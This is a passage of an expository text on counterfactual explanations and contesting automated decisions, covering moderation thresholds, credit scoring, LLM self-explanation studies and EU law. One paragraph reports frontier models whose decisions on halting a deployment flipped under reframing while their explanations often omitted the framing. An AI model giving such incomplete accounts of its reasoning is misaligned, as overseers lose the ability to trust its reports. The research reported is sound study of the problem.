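Here x is the original input, x′ is an altered version, f(x′) is the model's score for x′, y′ is the desired score, and d measures distance. The first term penalizes x′ for missing the desired score, and the second penalizes it for being far from x. The computer raises λ, which multiplies the first term, until the score is close enough to y′. The optimization software that trains a neural network by adjusting its weights on fixed data can also run this search, which adjusts the input while the weights stay fixed.

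A counterfactual is valid if running the model on the altered input changes the decision. It is minimal if no smaller change would change the decision. For the landlord comment, with the other scores unchanged, the claim "It would have stayed up with a reported-speech score of 0.90" is valid but not minimal. The same claim with a score of 0.45 describes a smaller change but is invalid, because 0.45 is still below the limit. With a score of 0.50, the claim is both valid and minimal.

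An invalid counterfactual is false, and a valid one may still be useless if it is far from minimal, like telling the applicant they would have got the loan with an income of a million.

This kind of explanation now has some support in European law. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about automated credit scoring, the Court of Justice of the European Union said it could be appropriate to tell people to what extent a variation in their data would have led to a different result.

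### The choice of scale

To find the nearest reversal, somebody has to decide how to compare a change in one score with a change in another. Suppose the platform in the landlord case knows the typical measurement error of each score, and divides each distance by it:

| Change that reverses the removal | Distance in score | Assumed typical error | Distance in typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported speech up | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3.0 |
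| Aim down | 0.21 | 0.15 | 1.4 |
| Threat down | 0.32 | 0.20 | 1.6 |

With the adjusted distances, the nearest reversal is a change in aim rather than a change in reported speech. Both results are correctly calculated. The raw distances show which score is closest to its limit, while the adjusted ones show which score ordinary error could most easily push across its limit.

In this case the adjusted distances would mislead a reviewer who checked only the nearest score. The aim score is about right, because the landlord did direct the threat at somebody. If the reported-speech score should have been 0.90, it is wrong by 0.55, or 11 typical errors, even though it looked the safest of the three. The typical error is a poor guide when the system has overlooked a quotation altogether. The reviewer would do better to see all three distances.

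Wachter and colleagues suggest the scale

d(x, x′) = Σ_k |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

where MAD_k, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance between people's values for feature k and the middle value. A change therefore counts for less in a feature that varies a lot from person to person. Adding up absolute differences also tends to produce explanations that change only one or two features, which are easier to read.

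They showed how much the scale matters with a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades. The table shows what would have to change for one Black student with a below-average prediction to get an average one:

| Distance measure | Earlier grade average | Entrance exam | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| (original data) | 3.3 | 28.0 | Black |
| Squared differences, unscaled | 5.3 | 28.9 | white |
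| Squared differences, scaled by spread | 3.4 | 33.4 | white |
| Absolute differences, divided by MAD | 3.3 | 33.5 | white |

The unscaled version attributes the prediction to the student's earlier grades, and the other two attribute it to the exam. All three change the student's race, which shows that the network's prediction for this student depended on it. But a counterfactual that doesn't mention race is no evidence that race was irrelevant, because the explanations for white students did not change race even though the same network produced their predictions.

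### Several answers, and some impossible ones

Several counterfactuals can be equally near. Suppose each of three one-word edits would make the platform keep the landlord comment. Deleting "down" lowers the threat score, replacing "you" with "Dracula" lowers the aim score, and replacing "told" with "texted" raises the reported-speech score. A user who sees only the deletion of "down" may conclude that they should have used milder language, while one who sees "texted" is much more likely to notice that the system missed a quotation. A platform that shows only one counterfactual therefore influences what the user will complain about. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different ones, partly because a single counterfactual may involve something the person can't change.

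Some counterfactuals describe people who couldn't exist. In the experiment with law students, the network took race as a number, 0 for white and 1 for Black, and the first search changed one student's race to −0.3. After the researchers allowed only 0 and 1 for race, the unscaled version still gave another student a grade average of −1.6.

Other counterfactuals are possible in theory but hard to bring about. The loan applicant could earn 2,000 more by changing jobs, but would then have no years in the job and only 30 points. Wachter and colleagues accept that their method treats features as independent, and they defend this for people checking their data for mistakes. A clerk who mistypes an income doesn't change how long the applicant has had the job. The defence is good for a reviewer checking whether the decision rested on wrong information, but it doesn't help an applicant planning for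 next year.

With images, the smallest change that reverses a model's decision may be a change to the pixels that people can barely see. With text, random edits often produce broken sentences. *LIME-LLM* (2026) instead has a language model write fluent alternatives, but warns that the language model can replace "terrible" with "poor" rather than "great", so the decision doesn't change.

### A score that isn't a probability

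A reported-speech score of 0.35 means a 35 percent chance that the writer is quoting somebody only if the score is calibrated, so that about 35 of every 100 comments with this score quote somebody. Without calibration, the margin of 0.15 shows how far the score would have to move to change the decision, but not how likely the removal is to be a mistake.

Models that state the same confidence can differ widely in accuracy. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, asked four models to predict whether they would refuse 300 sensitive requests, each in three wordings, and to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Each model then answered the requests in a fresh conversation. At a confidence of 5, Claude Sonnet 4.5's predictions were right 98.3 percent of the time, GPT-5.2's 89.8 percent and Llama 3.1 405B's 76.3 percent.

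The predictions were least accurate near the boundary. For requests that a model refused in about one wording out of three, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 77.8 percent of the time and GPT-5.2 only 66.0 percent. GPT-5.2 did no better than if it had always predicted "I will answer", which would have been right about two-thirds of the time. Each model had only a few dozen borderline requests, but these are where a reviewer would most want an accurate margin.

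### Asking a model where its boundary is

If a language model could name the smallest change that would reverse its own decision, nobody would need to search for it. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested whether seven models could do this. (Mayne also led the later study that found self-explanations useful for predicting a model's answers.) The models were Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two DeepSeek-R1 models, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. There were three tasks:

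- predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 from their age and education;
- predict whether a house costs more than $1.5 million from its area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors;
- predict whether a patient has heart disease from their age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol.

The researchers made the tasks small enough to run each model on every possible combination of values, between 1,600 and 1,936 per task, so they knew the smallest change that would reverse each decision. They then asked the model to revise the data so that its own answer would change. In one version they set no limit on the size of the change, and in the other they asked for the smallest change that would work.

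They measured distance by dividing the change in each feature by that feature's full range and averaging the results. For a house, one more bedroom on a scale from 1 to 5 is a quarter of the range, and averaged over four features it gives a distance of 0.0625. The excess distance is

excess = d(x, x′) − d(x, x*)

where x′ is the model's suggestion and x* is the nearest input that really reverses the decision. The results for o3, the most capable model in the study, were:

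| Task | Valid, no limit on size | Average excess distance, no limit | Valid, smallest change requested | Exactly the smallest change, when requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 100% | 0.16 | 49.6% | 26.2% |
| House price | 100% | 0.42 | 40.3% | 23.9% |
| Heart disease | 100% | 0.50 | 31.8% | 17.5% |

When o3 could make changes of any size, it always reversed its decision but went far past the boundary. When it had to make a house expensive, it chose the largest house in the dataset 46 percent of the time, with 10,000 square feet and the maximum value for every other feature. When the researchers asked for the smallest change, o3 usually stopped short of the boundary. The other models had the same problem, with changes that reversed the decision in about 10 to 67 percent of cases. No model found the exact smallest change in more than 32 percent of cases on any task.

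Suggested changes that are too small to change the decision are more dangerous for a reviewer because they sound precise. A loan applicant who hears that 29,000 would have been enough may reapply with 29,000 and be refused again.

Mayne and colleagues checked whether the failures came from an unstable boundary or from difficulty comparing distances. When they reworded the income task in 50 ways for Llama, 91.4 percent of its failed suggestions failed under every wording. Some models were poor at comparing distances, but o3 did so perfectly in a separate test. In the 30 DeepSeek reasoning texts they read, the model never tried to predict its own answer and wrote about the boundary as if it belonged to another model. Instructing it to predict its own answers raised validity on house prices only from 21.4 to 23.3 percent.

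### Later tests

These models are old now, and two studies from September 2026 found mixed evidence on whether the problem remains. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models to make minimal edits to texts so that their own verdicts would change. The texts were film reviews and short passages that either did or didn't support a statement. The smallest Llama model succeeded with about 4 percent of the film reviews and the largest with 89 percent. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

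These success rates look much better than o3's, but many of the edits may be larger than necessary, because nobody knows the smallest edit that would change the verdict on a film review. In the researchers' illustration, a "dull, predictable" film becomes "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising", which is well past any plausible boundary. There are also signs of the same trade-off between small edits and success. When Qwen 2.5 32B had to list the words behind its verdict and then change as few of them as possible, its edits to film reviews stayed closer to the original, but its success rate fell from 92.0 to 82.4 percent.

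Purkayastha and colleagues asked language models, including some newer ones such as MiniMax M2.5 and GLM-4.7 Flash, for the smallest realistic change to a medical case that would make a particular different answer correct. Only 228 of 900 attempts met their standard, and more than half of the failures did not change the answer. In one success, a model doubled a patient's weight from 50 to 100 kilograms, which doubled the correct dose of a drug. In one failure, GPT-4o mini changed a man with a bowel disease into a woman, which did not change the diagnosis. A DeepSeek model answered 81.6 percent of the original questions correctly but produced a valid change for only 10 percent of them. The exact rates are uncertain because other language models judged whether the changes were realistic, and no doctor checked them.

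Neither study mapped the whole boundary or tested the leading models of late 2026. Those models may well do better, but a reviewer has no good reason to accept a model's account of its own boundary when someone could test it by running the altered case.

### Finding the boundary by experiment

When only one number changes, such as income, testing altered cases can take very few runs. If higher income never hurts an applicant, a tester can try the middle of the range, discard the half that can't contain the boundary, and repeat. Seven runs narrow a range of 100,000 to less than 1,000.

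Comments have no such scale, and a language model may give different verdicts on the same comment. The boundary is then the point at which "remove" and "keep" become equally likely. Suppose a language model moderates the landlord comment. A tester could write several versions, from a bare threat to an unmistakable quotation, run each one 30 times and count the removals:

| Version of the comment | Removals out of 30 |
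|---|---|
| "People like you should be put down." | 30 |
| "My landlord told me 'people like you should be put down'. Is that legal?" | 24 |
| "My landlord sent me this threat: 'people like you should be put down'. Is that legal?" | 4 |

In this invented result, the boundary is between the second and third versions, and the edit that crosses it makes the quotation more explicit. The counts give only an estimate of the removal rate. If the true rate is 50 percent, 30 runs measure it to within about 18 percentage points, which is enough to distinguish a count of 24 from 4 but not 17 from 13. Narrowing that to 5 points takes nearly 400 runs of each version.

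Karvonen and colleagues automated this kind of search. An investigation with a dozen or so edits cost about $1.90, excluding the cost of running the model under investigation. Roughly half of that paid for the model that designed the edits, and most of the rest paid for checking the results. A lighter version cost about $0.90. A large platform could afford this for an appeal, but not for each of the millions of posts it may remove in a day.

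The search can find boundaries that nobody would think to look for. One model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". With "I love being accepted", the story remained a comedy. But a description of an edit doesn't specify its exact wording. When another agent redid the edits from their descriptions, about a tenth of the results didn't replicate, so a reviewer should ask for the altered text.

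Experiments can also expose influences that a model's own explanation omits. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on decisions such as whether to halt a deployment. Reframing a report reversed between half and four-fifths of selected decisions, but the models acknowledged the framing in only 20 to 68 percent of cases.

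### Who put the boundary there

An experiment can locate a boundary without showing why it is there. In the landlord case, somebody at the platform chose 0.50 as the limit for reported speech, and that choice sets the balance between removing innocent comments and leaving real threats up.

If a system's score is a calibrated probability p that a comment is a real threat, the balance has a simple formula. Removal is the better choice when

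p ≥ C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_missed)

where C_wrong is the harm of removing an innocent comment and C_missed is the harm of leaving a threat up. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is 0.50. If a missed threat is four times as bad, it is 0.20. No amount of data about comments can determine how bad one harm is compared with the other.

Without calibrated scores, the platform can count mistakes at different limits. Suppose it tests 1,000 labelled comments that all meet the conditions for threat and aim:

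| Limit for reported speech | Quoted threats wrongly removed | Real threats left up | Landlord comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 30 | 120 | stays up |
| 0.50 | 90 | 40 | removed |
| 0.70 | 170 | 10 | removed |

If every mistake counts the same, 0.50 is the best of the three, with 130 mistakes. If a missed threat counts five times as much as a wrongful removal, 0.70 is best, and if a wrongful removal counts three times as much as a missed threat, 0.30 is best. Whether the landlord comment is removed therefore depends on how the mistakes are weighted, even if its score stays at 0.35.

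Meta made a choice of this kind in January 2025. It limited automated flagging to the most severe violations and, according to the free-speech organization FIRE, raised the confidence its systems need before they demote a post. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) says that mistakes then fell by half while violating content stayed at about the same low level in most problem areas. Social Media Today pointed out that fewer mistakes could simply reflect less enforcement, and Meta's *False Positive Volume* acknowledges that the number of mistakes changes with the amount of enforcement. For example, if one removal in ten is wrong, a platform that cuts its removals from 1,000 to 500 halves its mistakes from 100 to 50 without judging any comment more accurately. The count of wrongful removals can't show whether the new balance is an improvement unless somebody also measures the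 harmful posts that now stay up.

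## What justifies overturning a decision

A user whose comment has disappeared usually wants it back, whether or not the platform changes its limits. To get it back, they need grounds that the platform would accept under its existing limits.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish recourse from contestation as ways of getting a different outcome. Recourse assumes that the decision was correct and looks for something the person could change. A refused borrower might pay off a debt, become a safer customer and get the loan next time. Contestation starts from the suspicion that the decision was wrong, for example that the borrower would have repaid the loan without changing anything, and looks for evidence to overturn it.

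One explanation can serve both purposes. "You would have got the loan with another 2,000 of income" is advice to a borrower whom the lender judged correctly, but it also shows that the lender's mistake caused the refusal if the lender recorded the borrower's income as 2,000 too low. The user who quoted their landlord could also reword the comment until the system kept it, but the original comment broke no rule, and rewording it would not correct the wrongful removal.

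### Correct by whose standard

Freiesleben and colleagues measure a decision against the decision maker's own principles. A bank wants to lend to people who will repay. Let y be 1 if an applicant would repay and 0 if not. The normatively correct decision is then simply

d* = y

Nobody can observe y on the day of the application, so the bank relies on features x, such as income and past debts, and accepts some risk of error by choosing a threshold τ. The epistemically correct decision is the one that the features support:

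d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, and 0 otherwise

Here p(x) is the true probability that someone with features x repays. The bank doesn't know p(x) either, and its records may be wrong. Its actual decision is

d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, and 0 otherwise

where p̂ is the model's estimate and x̃ stands for the features on file. A decision is normatively contestable if it differs from d*, and epistemically contestable if it differs from d(x).

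A decision can be wrong given the evidence and still turn out well. Suppose 90 percent of people with a certain record repay, and the bank lends to anyone with at least an 80 percent chance of repaying. Refusing someone with that record is epistemically wrong, even if that applicant would have lost their job and defaulted.

"Normative" doesn't imply moral approval here. These definitions deliberately leave out ethical objections to the platform's policy, such as the view that 0.50 is an unfair limit for reported speech. Most disputes never reach a court, so the person contesting a decision usually has to persuade the decision maker. The narrower standard makes this easier because it relies on principles the decision maker already accepts.

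### From an odd explanation to a wrong decision

People often hope to contest a decision with an argument like this:

1. The explanation shows how the model treats some feature in cases like this one.
2. That treatment conflicts with a sound expectation about such cases.
3. So this decision is wrong.

Freiesleben and colleagues found a good candidate in a standard set of 1,000 German credit records. A decision tree refused an applicant who had asked for 1,344, but would have approved a request for 1,382. LIME, which fits a simple formula to the model's behavior near one case, also gave the requested amount a positive weight. Asking for more money shouldn't improve anyone's chances, so something has gone wrong. But the mistake could be the approval at 1,382, and perhaps the model should have refused both requests. (This isn't a typical model or a typical case. The tree was right 68 percent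 of the time on data where approving everyone would have been right 70 percent of the time, and the researchers picked the refused applicant who was closest to approval.)

They prove a result for each of three pairings of an explanation with an expectation. All three results assume that the expectation is correct:

| Explanation | Expectation that it conflicts with | What the conflict establishes |
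|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual: a similar case with the other outcome | Continuity: very similar people should get the same decision | a wrong decision somewhere nearby |
| LIME: the direction in which a feature moves the score | Monotonicity: more of this feature should never lower the score | a wrong score somewhere nearby |
| Anchor: conditions that almost always lead to this decision | Sufficient reason: certain facts are enough for the opposite decision | a wrong decision somewhere nearby |

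"Nearby" means within a chosen distance of the case's recorded features. A model can make an error in that area and still decide the case itself correctly, and most models make errors somewhere.

When a counterfactual explanation presents two similar cases that should have got the same decision and didn't, one of the two decisions is wrong, but the explanation doesn't show which.

One of the paper's counterexamples, with a number slightly adjusted, shows how a person can find a real error and still have no grounds for overturning the decision. Suppose a lender describes each applicant by a single number x between 0 and 1, which happens to equal their true chance of repaying. The threshold is 0.5, so the lender should approve applicants above 0.5 and refuse the rest. Its model instead estimates the chance as 2x for applicants below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x for the others, so it approves everyone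 between 0.25 and 0.75.

An applicant at 0.20 gets an estimate of 0.40 and is refused. The counterfactual explanation says that an applicant at 0.26 would have been approved, with an estimate of 0.52. The two applicants are very similar, and it is right to expect the same decision for both because the lender should refuse both. The mistake the applicant has found is therefore the approval at 0.26, and their own refusal was correct.

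Monotonicity gives even less reason to overturn a decision. In the same example, an applicant at 0.60 gets an estimate of 0.80, and LIME correctly shows that a higher x would lower the score. Because that is the wrong direction, the scores around this applicant can't all be right. Yet the model correctly approves everyone between 0.50 and 0.70, so no decision in that range is wrong. The result for LIME also requires its formula to fit the model closely enough that the average squared error is smaller than the variance of the feature's own term in the formula. Otherwise, the wrong direction might come from the formula and not from the model.

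Two very similar applicants can get different decisions without either decision being wrong. A lender can properly refuse an applicant aged 17 and approve a nearly identical one aged 18. If every applicant had to get the same decision as someone very slightly better off, a chain of these small steps would give everyone the same decision. Any threshold separates some people from their near neighbors, so even a perfect system would produce some counterfactuals that look arbitrary.

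The result for anchors could be stronger. If certain facts are enough for approval and an applicant has them, then refusing that applicant is wrong, not just some nearby decision. Freiesleben and colleagues' counterexample avoids this conclusion only because its applicant, at 0.55, falls outside the rule, which covers applicants below 0.50. The stronger conclusion follows from the rule and the decision alone, without the anchor. For example, if "A comment that quotes a threat in order to ask for help should stay up" is a sound reading of the platform's policy, then removing the landlord comment was wrong, whatever any explanation shows. A moderator who reads the comment and restores it is reasoning this way.

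### Wrong values and missing facts

Instead of these conflicts, Freiesleben and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence for overturning a decision: a wrong input value, a relevant fact the model never saw, and disagreement among equally good models.

Wrong values are fairly common. A lender may hold a court judgment against someone else with the same name, or an out-of-date employment record. If the applicant proves that their true features are x, not the recorded x̃, and the model reverses its decision when run on x, the refusal is epistemically contestable. This assumes that the model decides correctly when given the right values. A lender could reject this assumption, but it would then be casting doubt on a model that it uses for everyone else.

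The applicant needs to see the values on file and find out what the model decides with corrected ones. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore recommend "what-if" access, which lets people run the model on a limited number of inputs they choose.

A decision can also be wrong when all the data on file is accurate. Suppose a program flags a student's essay as the work of a chatbot, and the student produces handwritten notes and a version history showing three weeks of work on the essay. The flag may have been reasonable based on the text alone, but the new evidence makes it unreasonable. Freiesleben and colleagues call such facts overruling evidence. E is overruling evidence if the correct decision based on the original evidence X differs from the correct decision based on X and E together.

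The philosophical support for this is the principle of total evidence, which holds that people should base beliefs on everything they know. Freiesleben and colleagues add a theorem that the best possible decisions based on more features include, on average, no more mistakes than the best possible decisions based on fewer. As stated, that holds only for a threshold of 0.5. Suppose a lender approves applicants whose chance of repaying is above 80 percent, and 200 applicants all appear to have a chance of 85 percent. A new fact then divides them into 100 with a chance of 95 percent and 100 with a chance of 75 percent:

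| | Approved but default | Refused but would have repaid | Mistakes | Harm if a default counts four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the new fact | 30 | 0 | 30 | 120 |
| With the new fact | 5 | 75 | 80 | 95 |

The number of mistakes rises from 30 to 80, but the total harm falls if a default counts as four times as bad as turning away a good customer. An 80 percent threshold makes sense only with that weighting. New evidence therefore still improves the decisions by the lender's own priorities, which is what the argument depends on.

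In practice, few organizations have a model that can take a student's notes into account, so the student has to explain why the notes matter, and the two sides negotiate. People will also submit the facts that help them and withhold the rest, which the theorem doesn't account for. Freiesleben and colleagues mostly assume that honest applicants and fair-minded lenders want the same outcome, and leave adversarial cases to later work. The landlord case is easy because the user could send a screenshot of the landlord's message if the platform doubted that the quotation was real.

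Some wrong decisions cannot be remedied this way. If a lender refuses an applicant because everything anyone could know suggests a default, and the applicant then wins the lottery and would have repaid, the refusal was normatively wrong, but nobody could have shown it at the time.

### When equally good models disagree

Training a model involves choices that the data don't determine, some arbitrary, such as the random numbers used to start the process. A bank that retrains its model with different choices may get many models that are about equally accurate overall but give different decisions for particular people. Researchers call such a collection a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

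Suppose a bank trains 100 such models. For one applicant, 70 refuse the loan and 30 approve it. The bank happens to have deployed one of the 70, so it refuses a loan that a model with a different random start might have approved.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove that

P(the model is wrong about this person) ≥ min(share that approve, share that refuse)

The bound here is 30 percent. The reason is simple, since there are only two possibilities:

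| Correct decision | Models that are wrong | Was this refusal wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| refuse | 30 of 100 | no |
| approve | 70 of 100 | yes |

Either way, at least 30 of the 100 models are wrong about this applicant, so a model drawn at random has at least a 30 percent chance of being wrong. But by the time the applicant complains, a model has been drawn and the bank has refused the loan. If refusing was correct, the 30 mistaken models are the ones that would have approved it. The chance that this refusal is wrong is then zero, even though the bound for a random draw is still 30 percent. The theorem therefore puts no lower limit on the probability that the bank's decision was wrong.

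The bound also does not depend on which side the deployed model was on. If the bank had deployed one of the 30 and approved the loan, the figure would have been the same.

We can't infer from the models' outputs alone that the applicant has a 30 percent chance of deserving the loan, because the models aren't independent. They were trained on the same data and use the same features. If those data make people in the applicant's line of work look less creditworthy than they are, all 100 models may reject a good customer. The bound would then be zero, and the decision would still be wrong. For the same reason, a platform could report perfect agreement among its models about the landlord comment if none of them accounts for quotations.

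Disagreement among the models is still worth knowing about, because it shows that the data and the bank's expertise didn't fully determine the outcome, and many people would object to losing a loan because of a random number. In this case, the bank can easily answer that objection by letting all 100 models vote, which upholds the refusal by 70 to 30. An applicant whom the deployed model refused but 70 models would approve has a much better complaint, because the vote would reverse the decision.

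The split also doesn't show how far apart the models' estimates are. Seventy estimates below the threshold and thirty above it could all be close to it, which describes a borderline applicant, or they could be scattered from 0.10 to 0.90, which suggests that the models are unreliable for people like this one. Training only a few models understates the disagreement. If the true split is even and the bank trains ten models, the smaller side averages about 38 percent instead of 50.

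Freiesleben and colleagues want organizations to report such disagreement to the person affected, and they count it among the grounds for reversing a decision. The theorem supports reporting the disagreement more than it supports reversing the decision. A 70 to 30 split is a good reason for a person to look at the case again, with any other evidence the applicant can provide.

### Whether a concept score is an input

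The reported-speech score of 0.35 looks like a textbook wrong value, because the reviewer can check it against the comment and correcting it reverses the removal. But the user never supplied the 0.35, and no clerk mistyped it. Part of the system, g, calculated it from the text, and another part, f, used it to decide. Whether it counts as an input depends on where the model is supposed to begin:

| Starting point | Input | Is the input wrong? | Kind of error |
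|---|---|---|---|
| The comment | the text | no | g misjudged the quotation |
| The concept scores | 0.92, 0.81 and 0.35 | yes, the 0.35 | f received a wrong value |

If the model's input is the comment itself, the theorem about wrong values doesn't apply. The theorem assumes a model that decides correctly when its input is right, but here the platform had the right text and the model still decided wrongly.

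If we treat the scores as the model's inputs, the theorem applies to f alone and requires only that the platform's rule gives the right decision when the scores are right. The platform wrote that rule to express its own policy, so it can hardly reject the rule. This seems the better way to treat the landlord case, because f takes only the three scores as input, just as a lender's model takes only the values on file.

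Correcting a concept's value won't work for every system that displays concepts. In the example of leaky scores for jokes, the rule gave the wrong decision even when it received the right scores, so the theorem's assumption was false. An opaque model whose concepts researchers found afterwards has no such value to correct.

Under the paper's definitions, removing the landlord comment is epistemically wrong on both views, because the text doesn't support removal. To prove this on the first view, the user must argue about the right decision for the whole comment, but on the second they can argue about one score and leave the rest to the platform's own rule.

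This limits Freiesleben and colleagues' verdict that explanations alone can't justify reversing a decision. They studied methods that describe how a model's output responds to changes in its input, and they expect the verdict to hold for other kinds of explanation too. But when a decision is computed from concept scores, displaying those scores discloses the decision's premises, and they accept a false premise as grounds for reversal. They could reply, correctly, that the words "My landlord told me" prove the score wrong and the display doesn't. But they want lenders to disclose an applicant's file, even though it takes other evidence, such as a payslip, to prove that an income in the file is wrong.

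A payslip is firmer evidence of someone's income than a reader's judgement is of the correct score for reported speech. The difference hardly matters for the landlord comment, because few people would deny that the writer is quoting somebody. It would matter more in a dispute about whether a sarcastic remark is a threat.

### What the GDPR requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, already lets people contest some automated decisions. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organization must at least let the person obtain human intervention,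 express their point of view and contest the decision. Laws that authorize such decisions must include their own safeguards.

A company can't avoid Article 22 simply by passing a score to another company. According to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a note by the Irish law firm Arthur Cox, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in 2023 that a credit score counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make or end a contract.

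Article 15 adds a right to see one's personal data and, for these decisions, to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor credit risk. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and sent her a score suggesting that her credit was very good.

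The Court held that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard. If the assessment behind the refusal differed from the score CK received, Dun & Bradstreet must also explain the difference. The Court said the purpose of these requirements is to let people contest decisions effectively.

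"Actually applied" reads very much like a requirement of faithfulness, which a fluent rationale unrelated to the model's calculation would fail. "Intelligible" rules out explanations that are faithful but unreadable, such as a printout of the model's weights.

The judgment is more cautious about counterfactual explanations, which show how different data would have changed the result. The Austrian court could find one sufficient, but the judgment doesn't require every company to provide one. By Freiesleben and colleagues' reasoning, a counterfactual wouldn't show that the refusal was wrong either. But the Court also pointed out that the opening words of Article 15(1) separately entitle people to check that their data are correct. If CK learned that a different address would have changed the result, and then found that the company had the wrong address on file, she would have the evidence that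 Freiesleben and colleagues ask for.

Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The Court said they must then give the information to the authority or court handling the case, which decides how much the person may see. It also found an Austrian provision incompatible with the GDPR because it generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at risk.

Freiesleben and colleagues say the GDPR arguably also covers what-if access and information about disagreement among models, partly because, under one of its recitals, organizations should minimize the risk of errors. The judgment's passage on variations gives some support to what-if access, but the judgment doesn't suggest that a lender must train rival models and report what they would have decided.

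### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Many decisions fall outside Article 22 because a person makes them with a model's help. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some of these. Under its current text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, an affected person can demand clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This right applies to decisions taken "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems, if they have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The systems are those listed in Annex III, except the ones for critical infrastructure. The list includes areas such as education, employment and access to essential services, so the right can cover graded essays and refused loans, but ordinary content moderation isn't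 on the list.

The article creates no right to have the decision reversed, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. According to a contribution published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, the GDPR is therefore likely to limit the article's practical effect.

The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, and the amendments that the European Union published that July didn't postpone Article 86, so the right is formally in force. But it depends on the rules that classify systems as high-risk, which the amendments postponed until 2 December 2027 for the systems on this list. A refused applicant probably can't make much use of the right before then. Even after that date, the Act will cover systems that were already in use only if their design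 changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

### Complaints about removed content

The landlord comment fits better under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, because losing one comment may not be significant enough for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires a platform that removes a post to give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement must include the facts and circumstances behind the decision, any use of automation, the law or term of service the platform relied on, and why the post breaks it. It must also tell the user how to seek redress.

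None of this requires the platform to reveal a reported-speech score. The notice "Our automated system found that your comment threatens a group with violence, contrary to our rules on threats" might come close to satisfying Article 17, but the user would learn nothing from it about the exception for quotations.

The user may not need to find out what the system got wrong. Article 20 requires platforms to run a complaint system and to reverse a decision when the complaint shows that neither the law nor the platform's policies justify it. That test concerns the comment, so the user can win by showing that they were quoting their landlord and that the policy allows it.

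The law is less clear about whether a person has to read each complaint. Article 20(6) requires platforms to take these decisions under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". In *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), Griffin and Stallman argue that this doesn't require human review of every complaint, since a recital uses the phrase "subject to human review" to describe complaint systems, not individual complaints. They also doubt that universal review would help, because YouTube removed 1.16 billion comments in three months and overworked moderators tend to approve whatever the software has decided. They would prefer experts to study representative samples of decisions and correct the system, with proper individual review for serious cases such as the loss of an account.

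Griffin and Stallman's practical case is strong, and correcting how a system scores quotations would help far more people than restoring one comment. Their legal case is more doubtful. Article 20(6) requires that the decisions themselves be made "not solely on the basis of automated means", which is hard to reconcile with a complaint that no person sees. If a platform adopted their reading, software might reject the landlord complaint using the same reported-speech score that caused the removal.

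## Whether explanations help people catch wrong decisions

A human reviewer protects the user only if the reviewer can recognize a wrong decision. To test whether explanations help, researchers show people a model's answers, some of them wrong, and record which ones they accept.

### Scoring a reviewer

In a useful test, people see wrong answers as well as right ones, and some of them see the answers without any explanation, so that the researchers can tell what the explanation added. The researchers also have to score right and wrong answers separately. Suppose a moderation system makes 100 decisions, of which 80 are right, and a reviewer checks all of them:

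| | Right decisions accepted | Wrong decisions accepted | Reviewer's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 56 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 66% |
| With explanations | 72 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 78% |

The explanations raise the reviewer's accuracy by 12 points, but the reviewer now catches only 6 wrong decisions instead of 10. In general,

accuracy = q · a + (1 − q) · (1 − b)

where q is the share of decisions that are right, a is the share of right decisions that the reviewer accepts, and b is the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer accepts. If a system is usually right, b hardly affects accuracy, although b is what matters to the person whose comment the system wrongly removed.

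Some researchers also ask people for their own answer before showing them the model's. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of this research, lists two measures that use those first answers. Relative AI reliance is how often people switched to the model's answer when they were wrong and the model was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people kept their own answer when they were right and the model was wrong.

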